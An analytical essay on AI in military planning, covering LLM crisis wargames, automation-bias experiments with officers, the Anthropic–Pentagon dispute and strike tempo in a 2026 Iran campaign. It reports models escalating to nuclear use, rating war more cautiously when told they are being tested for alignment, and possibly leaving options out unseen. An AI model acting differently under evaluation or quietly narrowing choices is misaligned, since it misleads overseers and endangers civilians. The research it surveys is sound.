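AI could also give commanders more choice. If staffs present only one real plan because they lack time to develop others, faster planning would address the cause. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent Congress a letter with five military options for Syria, each with its own goal, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues call it the document many civilians had been waiting for, and it came 25 months into the planning. Software that helped a staff produce something similar in a week would have been very useful, even if officers spent another week checking it. Ringquist and Thompson accept that AI can offer diverse courses of action, and in the Air Force's experiments the software produced ten options while people produced three.

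A commander who prefers 4 on the scale of force can get closer to that with three plans at 2, 5 and 9 than with a hundred plans between 8 and 10. The nearest of the three is one step away, while the nearest of the hundred is at least four. The hundred plans could also make 9 look moderate, because it is in the middle of the list.

A commander can make a long list more useful by asking for plans that differ in purpose or method, as Obama did when he complained that his options differed only in troop numbers. For the river crossing, the commander could ask for the best plan that avoids the northern site, or the best one that keeps losses below a set level. The commander could also change the weight given to losses to see whether the top-ranked plan switches sites.

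## Do AI models lean toward particular military choices?

A large language model has no scoring formula to inspect, so researchers look for its leanings by running it through simulated crises and counting its choices. Models differ, sometimes by a lot. But the same model can go from almost never using nuclear weapons to always using them when researchers change the setup, so how often it makes a choice in a simulation is a poor guide to what it would recommend in a headquarters.

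### From the first simulations to Payne's nuclear crises

Early evidence came from two 2024 studies, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarize in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

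In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

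GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Different stakes may explain part of the jump, because Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. Two of the games with deadlines ended in all-out nuclear war, but both times a rule that simulates accidents had raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

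### One model in three studies

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested something closer to staff advice by asking eight models to recommend one of five options to a named nuclear-armed country in 76 crisis scenarios. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use.

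On average, the models recommended nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% of the time when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. How a model leans in a crisis is also weak evidence of how it leans in other situations. Claude, for example, never recommended nuclear use, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

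Touchent (2026) made the nuclear option as attractive as possible in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* The model advised a country in the last round of a board game. According to the prompt, the leadership expected to win, a launch would win at once, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians.

All three studies included GPT-5.2:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
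|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear use or worse in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power against the clock | Tactical nuclear use or worse in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a country that wins by launching | Launch in every run |

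The rows count different things, and a long game offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Even so, the results vary far too widely to support a claim about GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's result may mostly show that the model follows instructions, since the prompt asked it to win and described a way to do so with no downside.

Language changed the answers of some models too, though five of the nine launched in most runs whatever the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Two allied staffs working in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model.

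### Scoring legal risk and civilian harm

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' method to the choice of targets. In each run, one model controlled six unnamed nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The war took place in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and everything else stayed the same.

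For legal risk, Drinkall counted two kinds of strike. Strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, conflict with the rule that armed forces must distinguish civilians from military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, can be lawful if the military gain justifies the harm. For moral harm, each of these targets had a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The score for a set of strikes $S$ is the average:

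$$\text{mean harm}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\text{expected deaths}_i$$

A run with two strikes on bridges and one on a hospital would have one civilian strike, two dual-use strikes and a mean harm of about 73. Drinkall also recorded the harm from the worst single strike in each run, which in this example would be 210.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
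| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean harm, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean harm, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

With 30 runs per model, some of these gaps could be due to chance. The number of civilian strikes differs significantly only between Llama and Gemini. Drinkall found little regional bias. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini hit dual-use targets more often in the Middle East and Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Llama also hit them more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

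Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. But each run involved 252 choices, with six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes per run, and even Llama made fewer than four. The models strongly favored other actions but did not rule out civilian targets. This could be a problem for a headquarters, because a reviewer who sees hundreds of acceptable suggestions may stop expecting an unlawful one.

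The scenario may also partly explain the rise in harm over time. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in geopolitical simulations, and the human participants also chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Playing a leader and drafting options

In all these studies the model picked actions itself or recommended a single one, whereas a planning tool usually drafts several options and leaves the choice to a person. A model that never backs down when playing a leader might still include withdrawal in a list of three plans. If it left withdrawal out, it would have some of the control that a human staff has over which options a commander considers, but these experiments didn't test whether models do this.

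A small check by Jensen and colleagues suggests that models answer differently when they aren't limited to a fixed menu. Allowed to reject the listed options and write their own, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The menu had offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate", so it probably made the models look more opposed to arms control than they would when drafting freely. A more direct test would give several models the same commander's guidance, ask each for three plans, and have experts record which kinds of plan are missing.

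Simulations also lack real stakes, so people in a wargame may be bolder than they would be in a war. A language model's choices depend on whether the prompt reads like a game, a test or a real request. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down.

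The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the ratings. This was the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths in 12 of them with it. A military evaluator who gives a model an obvious safety test may therefore see more caution than a commander will get later. Chupilkin tried only one very blunt sentence, so the effect of a more realistic test could be much smaller.

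### Could a commander notice?

A commander would find it hard to spot a model's leaning from experience alone. If a model made one recommendation in each of ten separate crises, a model with GLM's 23% rate would have about a 29% chance of recommending a nuclear threat or strike no more than once. A model with ERNIE's 8% rate would have about a 19% chance of recommending one at least twice. Ten cases are too few to tell the two models apart reliably, and few commanders face ten comparable crises.

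Asking a model the same question several times can reveal unstable advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks once can't know whether the answer is typical. But repetition won't expose a stable leaning. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. A better check for such a leaning would be to put the question to a different model, or to officers who haven't seen the answer.

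The advice can also change for reasons that commanders don't see. Developers shape a model's answers during training, through the data they choose and the behavior they reward. Whoever sets up the software then writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that prompts emphasizing coercion made all eight models it tested escalate more, while prompts emphasizing norms reduced escalation. A system prompt could have either effect, and an officer using the software would normally see only the answer.

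Suppliers can add rules about what a model may do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Users could see those refusals, but they might never know if a model left out an option or described it less favorably.

An update could also change which military choices a model favors. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models behind their online services without notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, Anthropic can't alter or shut down the copies of Claude on military systems once it has delivered them, and it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its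 cloud providers test it first. This makes a secret update unlikely, but a commander might still not know that the model had been replaced.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over who sets a model's limits left an unusually detailed public record. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

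The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the military should decide, within the law, how to use a weapon or tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation.

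Anthropic replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that the company had never tried to block a particular operation. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Courts have split over the labels. In August, the district court in California struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage terms, and noted that the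 government had largely abandoned its claim about access to deployed models.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

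A developer could train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, so the appeals court's worry applies even without remote access. Testing might catch this if the tests resembled real operations closely enough. The two contract restrictions, by contrast, were limits the Pentagon had agreed to follow. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the model could still answer a prohibited request.

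Neither restriction seems to cover drafting plans for a human commander. In January, Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all the Pentagon's AI contracts, but that clause doesn't determine how a model weighs losses against success. Replacing Claude with another company's model could change that weighting more than either side's contract terms would, even if the screen in the headquarters looks the same.

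## Do officers trust these systems too much or too little?

A model's leanings affect a decision only if people follow its advice. The few experiments on military personnel suggest that they do so less readily than critics of military AI often assume. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as comparable civilians did. Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from software. But participants judged one aircraft or one target at a time, which is much easier to check than a plan.

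### What counts as too much trust

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system didn't flag). The commander of the river-crossing brigade makes an error of commission by crossing in front of an enemy company that the software wrongly reports has left. If the software has no data on the rising river and nobody checks the water level, that is an error of omission.

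Researchers can measure errors of commission by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. To measure errors of omission, researchers have to create a problem that the system doesn't flag and see whether anyone finds it unprompted.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, explains that people have calibrated trust when they trust a system as much as its actual reliability warrants. An officer can have calibrated trust without accepting a system's advice exactly as often as it is right, and does better to reject the advice only when there is some evidence against it. Suppose a system tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones correctly 80% of the time, and an officer has no way to check. An officer who always follows it will be right 80% of the time. One who follows it 80% of the time, and picks at random when to do the opposite, will be right only 68%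 of the time ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$).

How often officers accept a system's recommendations can't show on its own whether they trust it too much. Officers who approve 95% of the recommendations may be careless, or they may be checking a system that is right 95% of the time. The right level of trust also depends on the location, since even a good detector can give mostly false alerts where military vehicles are rare.

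### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey in nine countries that used the same task.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice came with a statement that the adviser either had been extensively tested or was still in training. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

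To measure errors, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

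The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. The last row excludes the rounds with right advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The cadets still did much better than the civilians, although the 95% confidence interval for the cadets' rate is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%. The interval for civilians is 15.0% to 21.3%.

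The 45% is harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they received correct advice about 258 times. Rejecting it 229 times would mean rejecting it almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. More likely, the 229 includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already correct, so the AI agreed and there was nothing to change. These figures therefore can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. A better measure would count only cases in which someone began with a wrong answer and then received correct advice.

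Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as "extensively tested" as for one described as still in training, though both gave wrong advice equally often. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible, since testing is normally some guide to reliability. But the cadets were responding to a description, and an officer in a headquarters may also have little else to go on. If the developers tested a detector in summer and the brigade uses it in snow, an officer who trusts the label could be badly wrong.

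The civilians' weaker result may partly reflect how hard they found the task. They got 52% of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, while cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not fully correct for the difference between the groups.

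### Does knowing more about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes the larger survey of 9,000 adults that the civilian respondents came from. People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that complete beginners are wary, while people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it.

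Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because half of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. So knowledge of AI seems to help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them more stubborn.

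Armies that give officers a short introduction to AI might therefore move them from wary to overconfident. But the survey compared different people at one time, so researchers would have to test the same officers before and after a course to find out what it does.

The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more likely to see both its benefits and its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. But once Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as general military training, the academy's selection of students, or greater effort. The three years between the surveys could also matter, because many people first used chatbots in that time.

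### Evidence that officers hold back

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to high command than cadets. Most were aged 36 to 55. In October 2023, each officer read descriptions of nine invented military uses of AI and rated their trust in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the AI and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. Trust rose to 0.70 for the most precise systems and fell to 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians.

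Most of these officers seem to have adjusted their trust to what a system could do and what harm it might cause. But one said, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that isn't calibrated trust, because no evidence could change it. The same officer did accept that AI would be a big part of the future.

However, the officers were rating technologies and never received advice that they could follow or reject, so the trust they reported may not predict what they would approve. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve the use of systems they don't trust. A commander might likewise approve a doubtful plan if there is no good fallback.

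*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real decisions. Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to consider them more carefully.

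In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and the gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

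The finding counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But comparing two sources can't show whether people trusted either of them the right amount. Suppose half of the proposed strikes from each source were justified, and people approved 70% of the strikes based on human reports and 60% of the strikes based on software. Researchers would conclude that people were averse to the software, even though they approved too many of its strikes. To measure these errors, researchers would need to know which strikes were justified.

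Some people may ignore an AI system altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre published research that put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The researchers concluded that people don't always give any weight to an AI system's advice. Ignoring the advice would protect a commander from the system's mistakes, but would also waste whatever it got right.

### Why a more reliable system can get less scrutiny

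People check a system less carefully when it is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked hundreds of correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. US Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust their system before it misidentified friendly aircraft.

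The number of bad recommendations that a headquarters approves depends on both the software and the people checking it:

$$\text{share wrong and approved}=e\times m$$

Here $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and $m$ is the share of those errors that reviewers miss. In an invented example, a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 20% of its errors, so 2% of its recommendations are both wrong and approved. Developers then cut the error rate to 2%, but the reviewers relax and miss 80% of the errors, so 1.6% of recommendations are wrong and approved. The software makes a fifth as many errors, but the headquarters is only slightly safer. If the developers had cut the error rate only to 4% and reviewers had still missed 80% of the errors, 3.2% would have been wrong and approved, making the headquarters less safe than before.

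Better software is usually still worth having, since vigilance would have to fall a long way to cancel out the improvement. But to work out the benefit, an army has to measure $m$ as well as the software's accuracy, and remeasure $m$ after each major upgrade.

Officers can also come to trust a system too little after seeing it make a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms did better than people overall. An officer might therefore check a system's output too little for months, then reject the system after one bad recommendation, even though it is still better than the alternative.

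In their own experiment, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 Americans check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure after marking one as wrong, which suggests that effort matters too. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

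At West Point, cadets only had to choose between two answers, so rejecting advice took no more effort than accepting it. Rejecting a plan, however, may leave a tired staff with hours of work to produce another. Officers could therefore accept bad plans more often than the cadets' 8.3% suggests, even if they were just as skeptical.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, cites Beck's experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It also reports that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. This could explain why the same person defers to AI in one experiment and resists it in another.

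One proposed remedy is the "reliance drill", in which an organization tests whether its staff rely on AI too much. A headquarters could plant errors in the system's recommendations during an exercise and count how many the staff catch. Real errors may be too rare for such a test. If a system makes 50 recommendations a week and 1% are wrong, officers will see about one error every two weeks, while an exercise could include 20 in a day. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as an enemy unit missing from the map, because a drill that uses only wrong statements will train people to look only for those.

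### Does training solve the problem?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military personnel can use AI safely and effectively with training and practice, and the cadets' low error rate offers some support. The Israeli results also suggest that personnel don't simply approve every software recommendation. If armies can teach this kind of judgment, automation bias may be much less of a problem than laboratory studies of civilians imply.

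Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that training made the difference. An army could find out by randomly assigning some officers to the training and testing everyone afterward. Training individuals also wouldn't help if a headquarters' rules required them to trust a system too much. Kahn and colleagues think the distinction between individual judgment and headquarters rules matters for Israel's Lavender. They argue that its use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted, and that early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

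The experiment also required participants to give their own answer before they saw any advice, a safeguard that a headquarters may lack. Earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces overreliance. A commander who opens a ranked list of plans before forming a view doesn't have that protection. The cadets' result may therefore be better evidence for making people decide first than for letting trained people work however they like.

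Checking a plan is also much harder than checking an aircraft's identity. Cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but officers have no such guide to a correct river crossing. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased overreliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that helps an officer judge a single target may only make a complicated plan more convincing.

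Above all, the West Point experiment couldn't measure errors of omission because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, participants never had a chance to correct something without first receiving advice. In planning, the most serious omission may be an option that never reaches the commander. An officer could reject every bad plan the system proposes and still never think of making a show of force in the north while crossing in the south. Officers can be slow to notice a flaw even in a plan in front of them, as in the Army War College wargame.

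Researchers could test this. They could have a panel of experts find the best plan for a problem, then give officers a list of AI plans that leaves it out. Half of the officers would write down their own plan before seeing the list, and half would see the list first. The researchers would count how many in each group proposed the missing plan or asked for more options. They could then repeat the test with officers who had done AI training. If trained officers found the missing plan far more often than untrained ones, even when they saw the list first, that would be good evidence that training helps officers look beyond the options an AI gives them, as well as handle its wrong advice.

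## How much time is left to decide?

Researchers gave the West Point cadets ten seconds or less to judge each aircraft. In a war, the time limit can come from the physics of a threat, the enemy's speed, or a tempo that the commander's own side has chosen. Only the first two can force a commander to rely on software, because a side that chose its own tempo can slow down. This distinction matters for judging the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

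### Who sets the clock

One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would happen if the commander waited an hour. Suppose a missile is 60 kilometers away and approaching at two kilometers a second. It will arrive in 30 seconds, whether or not the commander has decided what to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defense systems can engage incoming missiles automatically if operators activate that mode. People then have to use their judgment earlier, when they decide whether to turn on the automatic mode and what the software may shoot at.

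The enemy sets the time limit for striking a mobile launcher that drives away ten minutes after firing, and for warning aircrews of threats. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who credits AI with getting threat intelligence to the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Nobody can review a warning in two seconds, but a pilot who avoids a threat that isn't there usually loses little. Deferring to software is much riskier when it leads to dropping a bomb.

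A missile factory will still be there in an hour, and probably next week. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war. An Israeli official quoted by JINSA (2026), a Washington policy institute, said "many weeks" of joint planning came first. Once the campaign began, US air supremacy let American aircraft strike "with relative impunity", according to the online journal Just Security. In Iran Watch's briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Hegseth said on March 31 that "we set the terms" and that the troops wanted "everything faster, higher op tempo".

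Iran's likely response still forced some of the speed. After the first bombs fell, Iran could hide its commanders, move its launchers and fire back, so a slow first day might have gotten Americans and Israelis killed. That reason doesn't apply to factories. On the last night before a two-week ceasefire in April, US forces struck 800 targets, and Hegseth said they had finished destroying Iran's defense industry, according to Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026). That deadline was real, but it came from the ceasefire, not from anything about to happen at the factories.

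People lower in the chain of command may not be able to tell whether their superiors chose a deadline or circumstances forced it. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the British defense think tank, says the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Whoever set the tempo can relieve that pressure, but an officer checking targets can't.

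### 13,000 targets in 38 days

O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), says the number of targets struck reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. Figures from US Central Command (CENTCOM) put that about a week later. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 on March 28, and the April 6 edition gives more than 13,000. The table's figures for earlier days come from The Jerusalem Post (2026) and Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), and its April 1 figure comes from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

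| Time since the start | Targets struck by US forces so far |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 900 in the first count, more than 1,000 in later accounts |
| 48 hours | 1,200 |
| 72 hours | 1,700 |
| About 4 days | More than 2,000 |
| Day 29 (March 28) | More than 11,000 |
| Day 33 (April 1) | More than 12,300 |
| Day 38 (April 6) | More than 13,000 |

The average is about 340 a day. Israel struck over 750 more targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

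Software can explain only part of this pace. In 2025, when Central Command was already using Maven, the United States hit just over 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen in 52 days, or slightly under 20 a day, by Airwars' count. The Iran campaign was about 17 times as fast, and much of the difference must come from the number of aircraft and their orders.

The first day's total is poor evidence that anyone checked 1,000 targets in a day. CSIS reports that the first day's strikes came from Central Command's long-standing target list. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against these targets. No public source gives the number of targets that were ready before the war.

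The published figures allow a rough upper limit on how many targets came from the original list. CSIS found that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, when the original list had probably begun to run out. If that pace held until March 28, those 19 days account for at least 5,700 of the 11,000-odd targets. That leaves at most five or six thousand for the first ten days, so perhaps half of the final 13,000 were never on the original list.

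According to Joint Base San Antonio's account of a briefing by Caine, 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they came up when aircraft were already in the air. The other 9,000 or so were planned before takeoff, which could mean years before or the previous afternoon. If the original list held no more than 6,000 targets, staffs must have developed at least 3,000 of the planned ones during the war. For those and the dynamic targets, the time available for review in wartime matters most.

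Early preparation has a weakness too, because a building's use can change after an analyst examines it. News reports have blamed outdated intelligence, among other things, for the first-day strike on a school in Minab.

### A review budget

The military hasn't published how many people checked these targets or how long they took. But simple arithmetic shows what different rates would allow. With $n$ reviewers on duty around the clock and $r$ targets a day, the average time for each target is

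$$t=\frac{1440\,n}{r}\ \text{minutes}$$

Ten reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day between them, assuming they do nothing else.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers on duty if each check takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 42 | 15 |
| 500 | 29 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 42 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 84 |

If a proper check takes an hour, ten reviewers on duty at all hours can check 240 targets a day. At 1,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need 42 people on duty, or 126 working eight-hour shifts. With only ten on duty, 760 targets a day would have to wait or get less than a proper check. Requiring two people to check each target independently would double the staff needed.

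Reviewers could spend an hour on each of the 100 riskiest targets and divide the remaining time among the other 900, which would get just over nine minutes each. This is sensible if someone can tell which targets are risky, but a clinic that the file wrongly lists as a warehouse will probably be among the 900.

Starting earlier helps far more. If the same ten people review the 1,000 targets during the 30 days before the war, they have more than seven hours for each. On the day itself, 14 minutes might be enough to compare the file with a fresh image, if one is available.

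Extra reviewers can check more targets at once, but they do little for dynamic targets, which may move before a check is finished. Hegseth said US forces made 200 dynamic strikes in a single night. Over 12 hours, ten reviewers splitting the work would have 36 minutes for each strike, but a launcher may leave after ten minutes.

A single commander who spent 16 hours doing nothing but approving 1,000 targets would have about 58 seconds for each. In practice, a commander working at this pace has to approve lists and rules and rely on others to apply them to individual targets.

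Software may also speed up some steps but not others. In the US process, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would mean, according to Defense One (2026). If software triples the number of proposed targets and the lawyer works at the same speed, a backlog forms. The commander can then add lawyers, hold targets back or accept shorter advice. Defense One infers from the school strike that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. That is plausible, but the Pentagon hasn't released the findings of its investigation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, also told Newsweek that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

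### Does each side have to hurry because the other might?

According to Al-Monitor (2026), Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says that cutting the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Such claims easily lead to the view that a side that reviews carefully will lose to one that doesn't, so both have to hurry.

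This reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. With invented numbers, the payoffs for one side might be:

| | Enemy reviews carefully | Enemy hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We review carefully | 3 | 1 |
| We hurry | 4 | 2 |

A commander scores one point more by hurrying, whatever the enemy does. The enemy reasons the same way, so both hurry and score 2 points each, when they could have scored 3 each if neither had hurried. Agreeing to slow down would be hard, because neither side can see how long the other spends on review.

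But the table leaves out the harm from mistakes. If hurrying causes mistakes that subtract $c$ points, the bottom row becomes $4-c$ and $2-c$. Once $c$ is greater than 1, careful review is the better choice even against an enemy who hurries. The possibility that the enemy will hurry therefore justifies doing the same only if the advantage of speed outweighs the harm from the mistakes it causes.

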